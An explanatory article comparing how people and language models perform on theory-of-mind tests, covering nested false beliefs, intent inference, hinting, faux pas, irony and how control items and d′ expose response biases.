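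GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, who had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. On goals that involved false beliefs, the older models did worse when the belief was second-order, but people and the newer models found first- and second-order goals about equally difficult. This suggests that one extra level of nesting no longer adds much difficulty for models like GPT-5. The result may not apply to tests based on reading stories, because a model that builds its own sequence of events can keep it simple, while a model that reads a story has to follow whatever happens in it.

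### Theory of mind or bookkeeping?

The rule extends to any depth. A third-order belief depends only on the events that A knows B knows C witnessed, and each further order adds another "knows". A short program can apply the rule as easily at the sixth order as at the second. ExploreToM's belief tracker works this way, and Slater and colleagues built their test on it.

Questions with more levels of belief can be easier. If A knows that B witnessed an event, then B did witness it, so each extra "knows" can remove some of the events that determine the answer but never add any. As long as nobody is wrong about who saw what, the answer either stays the same or moves back to an earlier location. After a few levels, only events that everyone watched together remain, and adding more levels changes nothing. A model that tends to name the first location in a story will therefore score higher on deep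 questions than its ability to track beliefs warrants.

A program that tracks each person's beliefs can still make mistakes, and the hard part is deciding who knows what about whom. *BeliefNest* (2025) presents a program that simulates nested beliefs and demonstrates it with a version of the ice-cream story. The seller tells John he is moving from location A to location B, then runs into Mary and tells her too. In the program's simulation of what John thinks Mary thinks, Mary goes to location B, and the paper treats this as the expected result. But the events the paper lists give John no way to find out that the seller met Mary, so the answer should be location A.

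In most second-order stories, the text hands this part over. It says outright that Anne doesn't realise Sally is watching, or that the mother doesn't see Peter. What remains is to keep the records separate, which people certainly need to do in order to understand each other, but which a program can do without any idea of what a belief is. Stories would test more if readers had to work out the crucial fact for themselves, for instance from Ayla having her back to the window. A high score at the fifth or sixth order says little about social understanding if the story has already stated who knows what. (Games in which players try to outguess each other test nested reasoning in another way.)

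### Controls

Braüner and colleagues noticed that in each of the four best-known second-order tasks, the first character thinks the second believes something that the first knows to be false. This seems to have been unplanned. In the ice-cream story, for example, John knows the van has left the park. In that story and the keyhole version of Sally–Anne, the two tasks where something moves, a respondent can therefore pass by always naming the original place.

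A family of test items based on the story about Ayla and Murat can rule out this shortcut. In every version below, the mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are out.

| Does Murat watch Ayla move the chocolate? | Does Ayla think he watched? | Where Murat will look | Where Ayla thinks he will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Toy box | Drawer |
| Yes | Yes | Toy box | Toy box |
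| No | No | Drawer | Drawer |
| No | Yes | Drawer | Toy box |

For the last version, Ayla could see a neighbour's son at the window and mistake him for Murat. She would then be wrong about what Murat saw, so "knows" in the tracking rule has to become "thinks".

Always naming the drawer gets two of the four versions right. So does answering where Murat will really look, or assuming that Ayla is always wrong about Murat. Answering with the chocolate's actual location gets none right. Random guessing among the three places would get all four right once in 81 attempts on average.

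Control questions need as much care. The "linguistic control" in the puppy story is a question about whether the mother knows that Peter saw the puppy. It is meant to check the child's grammar, but answering it requires judging what one person knows about another, so it isn't strictly a control question. In the Turkish study, if a child got a question like this wrong, the experimenter repeated it and the main parts of the story up to three times. This ensured that the children had understood, but it also rehearsed the fact they needed to answer the second-order question.

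A better control has the same length and grammatical depth as the test question but concerns only facts. The memory statements in Van Dijk's study contain as many facts as the mental-state statements, but they are less deeply nested. Reported speech can add the missing nesting. In an item Blackburn and colleagues planned to use, Jens tells Eva that his mother said Spiderman was boring, and the child has to say who said that Spiderman was boring. The sentence has one report inside another, like a second-order belief, but the answer is in the text.

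Asking children to explain their answers helps to identify lucky guesses, but their marks can depend more on wording than on understanding. In Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022), *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, a child earns one point out of three for saying that Anne hasn't seen Sally watching, and all three for saying that Anne thinks Sally doesn't know what happened, although both answers show that the child has understood the story. Language models readily produce sentences like the second, so this scale would probably favour them over children.

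None of these controls shows whether a model has trouble with beliefs in particular or with nested records in general. Extending the comparison that Sahin and colleagues made between beliefs and copied lists could show which it is. Suppose a branch office copies an address list from head office, and a warehouse copies the branch's list. If head office and the branch later update their lists, the warehouse still has the old address. Working out what the warehouse's list contains takes the same steps as working out what Ayla thinks Murat thinks, but doesn't involve anybody's mind. A model that answers correctly about the lists but not about the children would have a problem specific to beliefs.

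## Intent inference: what someone is trying to do or ask for

A belief explains an action only when combined with a goal. Sally looks in the basket because she wants the chocolate and thinks it is there. False-belief stories usually make the goal obvious, so they don't test whether a respondent can infer it. Tests of intent inference do, but the term covers two abilities. People infer goals from actions, as when they see a stranger running towards a bus and conclude that he wants to catch it. They also recognize requests in indirect speech, as when a guest says the room is stuffy and the host opens a window.

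Infants can recognise goals before they can talk, while understanding a hint requires some knowledge of how people ask for things politely. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) treat these abilities as separate in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Their battery includes a test of indirect requests, but they list recognising intentions among the abilities it doesn't measure.

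### Failed actions

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) devised a test for children too young to answer questions. He showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with an object and failed, then gave them the object. For example, the adult pulled at the two ends of a toy dumbbell, but a hand slipped off each time. A child who had worked out what the adult was trying to do would pull the dumbbell apart, which the adult had never managed, while a child who only copied movements would let a hand slip off too.

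Forty children took part, in four groups of ten, and each child was given five objects.

| What the adult did first | How often the children performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Performed the act successfully | 76% |
| Tried to perform it and failed | 80% |
| Handled the object in some other way | 20% |
| Nothing | 24% |

The last two groups are controls. Children can sometimes work out an object's use from the object alone, and the group that saw no demonstration shows how often they do. The group that saw the adult handle the object shows that interest in something an adult has touched isn't enough for children to discover its use. Nine of the ten children in that group copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, so children of this age do imitate the movements they see.

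In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart in much the same way. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who watched the person pulled it apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds understand people, but not objects, in terms of goals. But comparing only these two groups can't show whether the children saw no goal in the machine's movements or were just less inclined to copy a machine.

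A written version of this test would be much easier. A writer would naturally say that the adult "tries to pull the dumbbell apart", and "tries" gives away the answer. Verbs such as "reach for", "chase" and "look for" do the same. To still test intent inference, a vignette would have to describe only where the hands went.

### Working backwards from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a mathematical model of how people infer goals. Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that will achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would have produced them, using Bayes' rule:

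P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions, and P(actions | goal) is how likely the actions would be if that were the goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each possible goal and then divide each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose Priya leaves her office for either the library or the café, with equal probability. At each of two junctions, she takes the turn that better suits a trip to the library. Someone going to the library takes that turn with probability 0.8, and someone going to the café takes it with probability 0.2. If the two choices are independent given her destination, we can multiply their probabilities.

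| Goal | Probability beforehand | First turning | Second turning | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 94% |
| Café | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 6% |

After one turning, the library would have been 80 per cent likely. The starting probabilities matter too. If Priya goes to the café nine times out of ten, the same two turnings make the library only 64 per cent likely.

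Baker and colleagues calculated the probability of each action by assuming that people tend to choose efficient routes:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

An action has a higher value if it leaves a shorter route to the goal. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero, they move at random, and when it is high, they nearly always take the shortest route.

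To test the model, the researchers showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The version of the model in which the dot could occasionally change its goal matched their ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal.

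But a much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. It differed clearly from people's judgements on only a small set of trials, in which a wall with a gap stood between the dot and the goals. The gap was the quickest way to goal B, but the dot went around the wall. Its latest steps then fitted goals A and B equally well, so the rule gave them about the same rating. People rated A nearly twice as likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. A test made up of ordinary journeys would not have shown this difference, because the rule gives the right answer on nearly all of them.

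Even people's success on these trials is limited evidence that they attribute mental states. The model doesn't represent beliefs, since it assumes that the dot knows the whole maze. It follows a proposal by György Gergely and colleagues that infants understand actions using only the goal, the surroundings and an expectation of efficiency, where the goal is just a place or thing in the world.

### Goals in pictures, videos and action logs

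Psychologists also test goal reading with a comic strip task developed by Yves Sarfati and colleagues. As Eddy describes it, the respondent sees a few drawings of someone doing something, such as preparing a bath for a baby, and chooses the right ending from three pictures. The 30 stories avoid emotions, false beliefs and conversation, so Eddy considers the task a relatively pure measure of understanding intentions. Later versions add control stories about physical causes, such as what happens to a falling object.

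This resembles the test that Premack and Woodruff gave the chimpanzee Sarah and has the same weakness, because a respondent who knows how bath time usually goes can pick the right ending. The task is also easy for most adults. According to *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, average scores were at least 80 per cent of the maximum in 59 per cent of the groups that took it, and in a much larger share of the healthy groups.

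Longer and less predictable sequences make it harder to rely on a familiar routine. *MMToM-QA* (2024) is a benchmark of videos of a person moving around a home, each with a written description of the scene and the actions. The videos average 36 actions. The 300 questions about beliefs and 300 about goals each require choosing which of two statements is more likely to be true.

The 300 goal questions come in four types, one of which requires inferring the goal of a person with a false belief. This type is useful because it separates what people want from what they walk towards. Suppose a man goes to a cupboard that contains only plates. He probably wants a plate if he knows what is in it, but he may well want a biscuit if he thinks the biscuits are there. In the false-belief case, inverse planning has to use P(actions | goal, belief), and a respondent who names what is in the cupboard will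 be wrong.

*MuMA-ToM* (2024) adds a second person, which opens the same action to more interpretations. If Jessica leaves a book on the table where David will look for it, she may be helping him, but only if she knows he wants it. The questions cover beliefs, social goals and what one person believes about another's goal. Some events appear only in the video and others only in the text, which may be a conversation. The paper also presents a method that combines inverse planning with language models.

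Two shortcuts can undermine any test of this kind. If the video or log includes the outcome, a respondent can simply report that outcome as the goal. Baker and colleagues avoided this by stopping each animation early. A respondent can also ignore the actions and name the most common goal, which amounts to using P(goal) alone. For example, it could answer that a person opening a fridge wants food, since people do this far more often to get food than to check the light. A test can control for this by using the same pair of possible goals in two matched sequences, with actions that point to the common goal in one and the unusual goal in the other.

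### Accidents

People also cause outcomes they didn't intend. Tests of whether a model can tell the difference keep the outcome the same and change what the person knew or meant to do. The stories in Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, are easy to adapt for this purpose. GPT-4 produced them in matched variants by filling in a template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one variant but not in the other.

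The original questions ask what Noor believes and will do, and the story states what she wants. In some variants, respondents must infer her belief from her action, which is inverse planning with a known goal and an unknown belief. The early 2023 version of GPT-4 showed a pattern of answers similar to people's but was less reliable, and the other models performed poorly.

We can turn this into a test of intention by adding that the customer is allergic to almonds and that Noor knows it. She serves the drink in every version.

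| What Noor thinks is in the pitcher | What is in it | What happens to the customer | Was Noor trying to harm the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat milk | Oat milk | Nothing | No |
| Oat milk | Almond milk | Falls ill | No |
| Almond milk | Almond milk | Falls ill | Yes |
| Almond milk | Oat milk | Nothing | Yes |

A model that judges intent by the outcome gets only two of the four versions right. The last two versions also need a sign of motive, such as an earlier quarrel, because someone who knows about a danger may just be careless.

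These versions partly repeat the false-belief test, because a respondent who can track beliefs will find them easy. But if Noor slips, for example by tripping and spilling hot coffee on the customer, she isn't mistaken about anything. Her body doesn't do what she meant it to, as when the hand slid off the dumbbell. A good set of items includes both mistakes and slips. Meltzoff cites studies from 1980 in which three-year-olds could distinguish intended actions from unintended and mistaken ones. Many children of that age still fail the Sally–Anne task, which suggests that they don't rely on false-belief reasoning to recognise every accident.

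### The hinting task

The standard test of indirect requests is the hinting task, which Rhiannon Corcoran and colleagues published in 1995 for people with schizophrenia. It has ten vignettes, each ending with a hint. Here is an invented item in the same style:

Leila and Omar are leaving a party. Omar is looking for his car keys. Leila says, "The last bus has already gone." What does Leila really mean?

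A good answer is that Leila wants Omar to drive her home. If the respondent says only that she is annoyed with the bus company, the examiner adds a plainer hint, such as Leila mentioning how close she lives to Omar, and asks what she wants him to do. A correct answer earns two points on the first attempt and one on the second, and the maximum score for the test is 20.

It's less clear how complete an answer has to be. In one of the original items, Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and tells John, who is standing behind her, that they are a nuisance. The original rules give full marks for saying that Patsy would like help. A later, stricter version requires saying that she wants John to help. Klein, Springfield and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring mentalizing*, marked the same answers under both sets of rules. The figures below are from the first time each person took the test.

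| | Original marking | Stricter marking |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people with schizophrenia | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Average score, healthy people | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Perfect scores, people with schizophrenia | 8% | 1% |
| Perfect scores, healthy people | 20% | 5% |
| Internal consistency, healthy people | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The stricter rules lowered both groups' scores by about two points. They greatly reduced the number of perfect scores, but hardly changed the difference between the groups or how consistent the items were with each other. Some of the lost points may reflect how people phrased their answers, since a person who says that Patsy "wants a hand" has probably noticed that John is the only one there to help.

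This matters for comparisons with language models, which tend to write long, complete answers. Strachan and colleagues also marked strictly. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than the 48 human participants, although a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if GPT-4 and people were equally good. Its lead could partly reflect more complete answers. GPT-3.5 scored about the same as people, and LLaMA2-70B scored clearly lower.

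People and LLaMA2-70B both did better on the new items than on the published ones, which counts against memorisation by LLaMA2. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the new items may have been easier and always came last. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the difference between published and new items was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

These results are from 2023. Healthy people score close to the maximum on the published items and GPT-4 did at least as well, so the items are unlikely to distinguish today's leading models from one another.

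### When a remark is only a remark

A more basic flaw of the hinting task is that every story ends with a hint, so a respondent can assume from the start that the speaker wants something and only has to guess what. Many of the remarks also follow a stock pattern in which someone mentions a problem to a person who could solve it. In Eddy's example, a girl whose birthday is coming up tells her father how much she loves dogs. A model could learn from ordinary text that such remarks usually lead to offers of help, and answer correctly without considering what the speaker knows or wants.

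The indirect request test that Jones and colleagues used deals with this by including cases where the same sentence is not a request. It has 16 pairs of short passages. In one pair, a character says it's cold in a room where the heater is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the heater, the remark may be a request to turn it on. If the speaker does know, it is more likely to be a complaint. The respondent has to say whether the speaker is making a request.

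The 69 human participants were right 62 per cent of the time. The GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, an early model by today's standards, was right 50 per cent of the time because it treated every remark as a request. The difference between the two scores was not statistically significant, but the answers behind them were very different. If half the speakers know about the obstacle, accuracy depends on two rates:

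accuracy = ½ + ½ × (H − F)

H is how often respondents answer "yes" when the speaker doesn't know about the obstacle, and F is how often they answer "yes" when the speaker does. The difference H − F measures sensitivity, which is how well the answers distinguish the two cases. For people, an accuracy of 62 per cent implies a difference of about 24 percentage points. The model always answered "yes", so both rates were 100 per cent and the difference was zero. The hinting task would not have revealed this response bias.

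The low human score suggests that the question was ambiguous. Someone who knows the heater is broken might still be asking for a blanket, and "yes" would then be a sensible answer. It would be clearer to ask about one particular request. For the story about the last bus, the question could be whether Leila is asking Omar to drive her home in his car. Her words stay the same in all four versions:

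| Situation | Is she asking for a lift? | Treat every remark as a request | Treat it as a request if Omar could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's car is outside | Yes | Right | Right |
| Omar's car won't start, and Leila doesn't know | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Omar's car won't start, and Leila knows | No | Wrong | Right |
| Omar's car is outside, and he has just asked Leila why she is putting on a cycling helmet | No | Wrong | Wrong |

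Each shortcut gets two of the four versions right, as does always answering "no". The second and third versions differ only in what Leila knows, so a respondent has to take her knowledge into account to get both right. In the last version, Omar could easily give her a lift, but her remark answers his question. Researchers would still need to check that people agree on the answers, because a hint is often deliberately vague so that the speaker can deny having asked for anything. (Remarks that mock or criticise someone are a separate problem, which irony tests cover.)

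## Faux pas: an offence the speaker did not know they were giving

In a faux pas, a speaker hurts someone by accident because they don't know, or have forgotten, something important. In one test story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Lisa apparently thinks the curtains came with the house, so she doesn't know she has insulted Jill's taste.

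### The stories and the questions

*Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) has ten stories with a faux pas and ten control stories without one. The child has to say whether somebody said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether the speaker knew or remembered the crucial fact, and also has to answer a control question about the story. The child earns a point for a story only if all four answers are right.

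Some of the stories come in pairs. In one faux pas story, James drops a toy aeroplane that he gave Richard for his birthday. Richard has forgotten who gave it to him and tells James not to worry, because he never liked it. In the matching control story, Simon drops a toy car he gave Robert, and Robert says it was only an accident.

*Recognition of faux pas by normally developing children* reports that, among children aged 7, 9 and 11, older children did better than younger ones and girls did better than boys. Children aged 9 to 11 averaged 8.2 stories out of 10.

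The adult version, the *Faux Pas Recognition Test* (Stone and Baron-Cohen, 1998), asks more about why the remark was awkward and why the speaker made it. Adults make mistakes too. In *Social cognition, psychosocial development and well-being in galactosemia* (Bry, Propice and colleagues, 2024), 27 healthy adults took a short French version and averaged 83 per cent on the faux pas stories and 94 per cent on the control stories. These figures exclude stories that a participant had misunderstood.

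### What a full answer contains

| Part of the answer | In the curtain story | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker didn't know | Jill has only just bought the curtains | Did Lisa know the curtains were new? |
| What the listener felt | Jill is probably hurt | How do you think Jill felt? |
| Which norm the remark broke | Don't insult something a friend has just chosen | Why shouldn't Lisa have said it? |

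The children's version has no question about the listener's feelings. The German adult version that Holl-Etten and colleagues used does have one.

The "why" question requires less theory of mind than it seems to, because under Stone and Baron-Cohen's scoring guide the answer doesn't have to mention anybody's mental state. If someone jokes about illness in front of John, who is dying, "because John is terminally ill" is enough. The guide also shows why a yes-or-no question about whether somebody said something wrong is not enough. In one story, a neighbour mistakes a girl called Sally for a boy. One patient noticed that the neighbour had said something wrong but missed the faux pas, answering that the neighbour shouldn't have called Sally little because children like to feel grown up.

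### The first results on language models

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg gave the children's test to 14 models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (2023). No model got all four questions right for more than 4 of the 10 faux pas stories.

The control stories revealed a strong response bias in some models. Flan-T5-large, a small Google model, detected 9 of the 10 faux pas, more than any other model with listed scores, but it also wrongly found an offensive remark in all 10 control stories. ChatGPT detected only 6 faux pas but was right about every control story.

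All the models except ChatGPT failed the control stories as a whole, because the second question asks what the person said that they shouldn't have, and in a control story nobody has said anything wrong. The models picked out an innocent remark or made one up. Some did this just after answering that there was nothing offensive. This is a problem with misleading questions and is weak evidence about theory of mind.

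Shapira and colleagues used yes-or-no questions because free-form answers were hard to mark. When ChatGPT answered the first question freely, 18 of its 20 answers contained the right answer, but all 20 also hedged. A generous reader could easily credit it with an understanding it had not shown.

### GPT-4's caution and LLaMA2's perfect score

Strachan and colleagues included faux pas in their five-test battery but left out the control stories, and the right answer to the one question they scored was always "no". LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on this one, with a perfect score in 14 of its 15 sessions. GPT-4 did worse than people, and Holl-Etten and colleagues put the scores at about 60 per cent for GPT-4 and 90 per cent for people. GPT-3.5 was almost always wrong on every story but one.

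The marking rule doesn't explain this ranking. When Strachan and colleagues required correct answers to all four questions, human scores fell, but GPT-4 still scored about 27 percentage points below people, and LLaMA2-70B scored about 13 points above them.

Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt the listener. They failed on what the speaker knew, and nearly always in the same way, by answering that the story didn't give enough information. Only 2 of their 349 wrong answers claimed that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

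- Failure of inference: the models can't work out what the speaker knew.
- Buridan's ass: the models think of the right explanation but can't choose between it and the alternatives. (The name comes from a donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good bales of hay.)
- Hyperconservatism: the models find ignorance the most likely explanation but are too cautious to commit to it.

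To decide between these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Richard remembered or didn't remember who gave him the aeroplane, instead of simply asking whether he remembered. A model that couldn't make the inference should still fail, and one that couldn't choose should list several explanations as equally plausible. A model that was merely cautious should now give the right answer. GPT-4 was right about all 15 stories in all 15 sessions. GPT-3.5 improved greatly but failed to notice the faux pas in about 9 per cent of cases.

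This result favours hyperconservatism, but it has two weaknesses. The models' explanations of their answers were mostly circular, for example that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. And the right answer was still the same for every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100 per cent.

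An anonymous reviewer had raised a similar problem with the first draft, as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows. Without giving GPT-4 a story, the reviewer asked it whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, and it nearly always answered "yes". Strachan and colleagues replied that a bias towards "yes" couldn't explain GPT-4's errors, since GPT-4 almost never answered "yes" to the question about knowledge. But they accepted that a bias towards saying the speaker didn't know could explain the high scores, and ran another experiment to check.

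The reviewer also argued that a model too cautious to pass the faux pas test should fail the hinting task, since both require going beyond the text. Strachan and colleagues answered that the hinting task invites speculation, while the faux pas question requires committing to a conclusion. Their reworded question supports this, because it changed little except how much commitment the answer required. They also suggest that the caution comes from training GPT models not to make things up. That is plausible, but they didn't compare GPT-4 with a version that lacked this training.

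### Three versions of the same story

The new experiment, the one with Amanda and the former poet Michael, used six stories, each in a faux pas version (the speaker seems not to know the crucial fact), a knowledge-implied version (the speaker seems to know it) and a neutral version. Each model gave 90 answers per version, and people gave about 300.

People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often for the knowledge-implied version. LLaMA2-70B also answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version, so the story had some effect on its answers. But its answers didn't differ reliably between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions.

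The evidence that LLaMA2 treats those two versions alike is fairly weak, since its answers were only about 1.8 times as likely if it does as if it does not. Still, it is enough to cast doubt on LLaMA2's perfect score on the standard test, where it is always correct to assume that the speaker did not know.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Measuring this kind of bias requires stories in which the speaker did know. The hit rate is how often a respondent answers "didn't know" when the speaker really didn't. The false-alarm rate is how often the respondent gives that answer when the speaker did know. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

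d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. The same two values give a measure of response bias:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A negative c means that the respondent leans towards "didn't know". Suppose three models each read 20 faux pas stories and 20 stories in which the speaker knew:

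| | "Didn't know", faux pas stories | "Didn't know", other stories | Score on faux pas stories only | Score on all 40 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 | 4 | 90% | 85% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Model B | 19 | 15 | 95% | 60% | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Model C | 20 | 20 | 100% | 50% | 0 | −2.0 |

For model A, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.20), or 1.28 − (−0.84), which is 2.12. Model C always answers "didn't know", so both its rates are 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of "didn't know" answers and 1 to each story total, which makes both rates 20.5/21 and d′ zero. A test with only faux pas stories ranks the three models in the reverse of their order by d′.

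Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, as in the indirect request test, is simpler than calculating d′ but can mislead when a respondent has a strong bias. A hit rate of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent differ by 38 points, while rates of 98 and 84 per cent differ by 14, yet d′ is about 1 in both cases. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the second respondent can tell the stories apart about as well as the first, but is much more inclined to answer "didn't know".

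Strachan and colleagues also report how often each respondent said that somebody in the story had said something they shouldn't have. We can use these figures to calculate d′ for noticing an offence, counting "yes" answers to the neutral version as false alarms:

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied | d′, faux pas against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% | 3.5 |
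| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% | 2.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

LLaMA2-70B reported an offence in every story, including the one in which Amanda only asks where the bar is. The other d′ values are rough. If GPT-3.5's true hit rate were 98 per cent instead of 100, its d′ would fall to about 1.5. The d′ for people is probably too low, because some who answered "no" may have noticed the offence but not blamed the speaker.

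Even these versions leave a shortcut open, since nobody in them insults anyone on purpose. A respondent could answer "didn't know" whenever a remark is rude. A stricter set of versions would separate rudeness from ignorance:

| What Lisa did earlier | What she says now | Did she know the curtains were new? | Is it a faux pas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The curtains are horrible | No | Yes |
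| Helped Jill choose them, then quarrelled with her | The curtains are horrible | Yes | No, an insult |
| Nothing relevant | Jill is lucky the last owners left such nice curtains | No | No |
| Helped Jill choose them | They look even better than in the shop | Yes | No |

The rule about rudeness gives the wrong answer about Lisa's knowledge in the second and third versions.

### Is "not enough information" a mistake?

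Another reviewer agreed with GPT-4. The first draft of the paper used a story about Kim, who has baked an apple pie for her Uncle Tom. When she brings it out, he says he loves pies, except apple. The reviewer thought it was unclear whether Tom knew what kind of pie it was, and knew someone who had had much the same experience with a banana cake. Strachan and colleagues checked their data and found that only 78 per cent of people had given the expected answer, the second-lowest figure for any story. They replaced the example with the curtain story, for which 92 per cent had given the expected answer.

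The strength of the evidence differs between these stories. Lisa's hope that Jill will get new curtains makes little sense if she knows the current ones are new. Suppose she is equally likely to know or not know, and would make the remark one time in 50 if she knew and one time in 5 if she didn't. Given the remark, it is then about 91 per cent likely that she didn't know. The best answer to whether she knew is therefore "probably not". "No" slightly overstates the case, and "there isn't enough information" ignores the evidence of the remark.

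Being unsure is right when a story gives no clue. In the neutral versions, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people, so its caution was arguably more appropriate there. But it was also unsure in 17 of 90 answers to the knowledge-implied versions, where none of the 298 people were. Marking would be fairer if it accepted "probably not" for a faux pas and "can't tell" for a neutral story. Strachan and colleagues tried crediting any answer that mentioned ignorance as a possibility, but this raised the GPT models' scores only slightly.

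Instructions can reduce this caution. Holl-Etten and colleagues found in a pilot that GPT models often offered several possible answers, so they wrote prompts to discourage this. GPT-4 then came close to human accuracy on the adult test, but its score combines six questions per story and leaves out the control stories, so it isn't directly comparable with Strachan and colleagues' result. Shapira and colleagues told models to give the most probable answer when in doubt. ChatGPT was still wrong about what the speaker knew in 3 of 10 faux pas stories, so caution may not explain all of its errors.

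Caution can also make an answer less useful. Holl-Etten and colleagues were interested in whether a model could help autistic people make sense of social situations, a task for which clear answers are more useful. In their study, up to 42 per cent of GPT-4's responses contained words such as "maybe" or "probably".

All these scores come from old models, because Holl-Etten and colleagues collected the answers in November 2023, though they published their paper in 2026. GPT-4 already scored 100 per cent on the reworded question, so a leading model of 2026 would probably do well on the standard stories. It's harder to predict how readily such a model would commit to an answer, because that depends on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty.

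### Writing a faux pas and telling a white lie

Shapira and colleagues also asked models to write ten faux pas stories. ChatGPT produced eight, but each one stated what the speaker didn't know. In one, Clair tells a dinner party about an annoying woman she met on a trip, and the narrator adds that Clair doesn't realise the woman is among the guests. When the researchers asked for a version without such explanations, ChatGPT either changed nothing or deleted the sentence, so the reader didn't know the woman was there either. A good faux pas story lets the reader know something the speaker doesn't, and writing one was harder for the model than answering questions about one.

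Other tests cover only part of what a faux pas involves. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) adapted 20 faux pas stories so that the model had to choose which character to comfort. A model can choose correctly by noticing who was hurt, without considering what the speaker knew.

A white lie is the reverse of a faux pas, because the speaker knows what would hurt and hides it. If Lisa hates the curtains but calls them lovely because she knows Jill has just chosen them, she is being tactful. To recognise Lisa's lie, a respondent has to work out what she really thinks, what she wants Jill to think, and that she is trying to spare Jill's feelings. *TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand white lies.

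The words alone don't show that a remark is a white lie, so a good test would keep them the same and vary what happened earlier. "They're lovely" is a white lie if Lisa has told her husband that she can't stand the curtains, and a sincere compliment if she has asked him to buy the same ones. If she hates them and is about to ask Jill for a loan, it may just be flattery.

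## Irony: meaning something other than the words say

A white lie and an ironic remark can use exactly the same words. If Lisa tells Jill that her hideous curtains are lovely, she hopes Jill will believe her. If she says it again to her husband on the way home, she expects him to realise that she thinks the opposite. To understand her, he has to infer that she doesn't believe what she is saying, that she doesn't want him to believe it either, and that she is expressing an attitude, in this case scorn. (Sarcasm usually means irony that criticises someone, but many studies use the two words interchangeably.)

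### Echo and pretence

The attitude helps explain why people use irony. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, describe a woman who is eating a disappointing lunch at a restaurant a friend recommended and tells her companion that the food is delicious. He is eating it too, so if she only wanted to tell him it was bad, the remark would be uninformative and needlessly indirect.

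In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought she attributes to someone else, or to her earlier self, and shows that she finds it ridiculous. On this account, the woman is echoing her friend's recommendation. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that she is pretending to be someone who would say this sincerely, and mocking that person and anyone who would agree.

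Both accounts allow for ironic remarks that don't state the opposite of what the speaker thinks. After the same lunch, the woman could ask whether her companion had remembered to take the restaurant's business card. A question can't be false, but she would be using this one to make fun of the idea that they would ever want to come back.

In a 1984 study by Julia Jorgensen and colleagues, a character who had found her way said, "We are definitely lost!" Readers were more likely to take this as irony if someone had said earlier that they were getting lost. The echo account predicts this, but the earlier remark also gives the speaker somebody to imitate, so the result doesn't rule out the pretence account.

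### One sentence in four situations

Suppose Nina and Tom are at a lake, the water is freezing, and Nina says, "The lake is lovely and warm."

| Situation | Does Nina believe it? | Does she want Tom to believe it? | Is she mocking someone's idea? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't been in, and has misread the thermometer | Yes | Yes | No | Mistake |
| She has just been in, and wants to trick Tom into jumping | No | Yes | No | Lie |
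| They are both in the water, shivering, after Tom promised it would be warm | No | No | Yes, Tom's promise | Irony |
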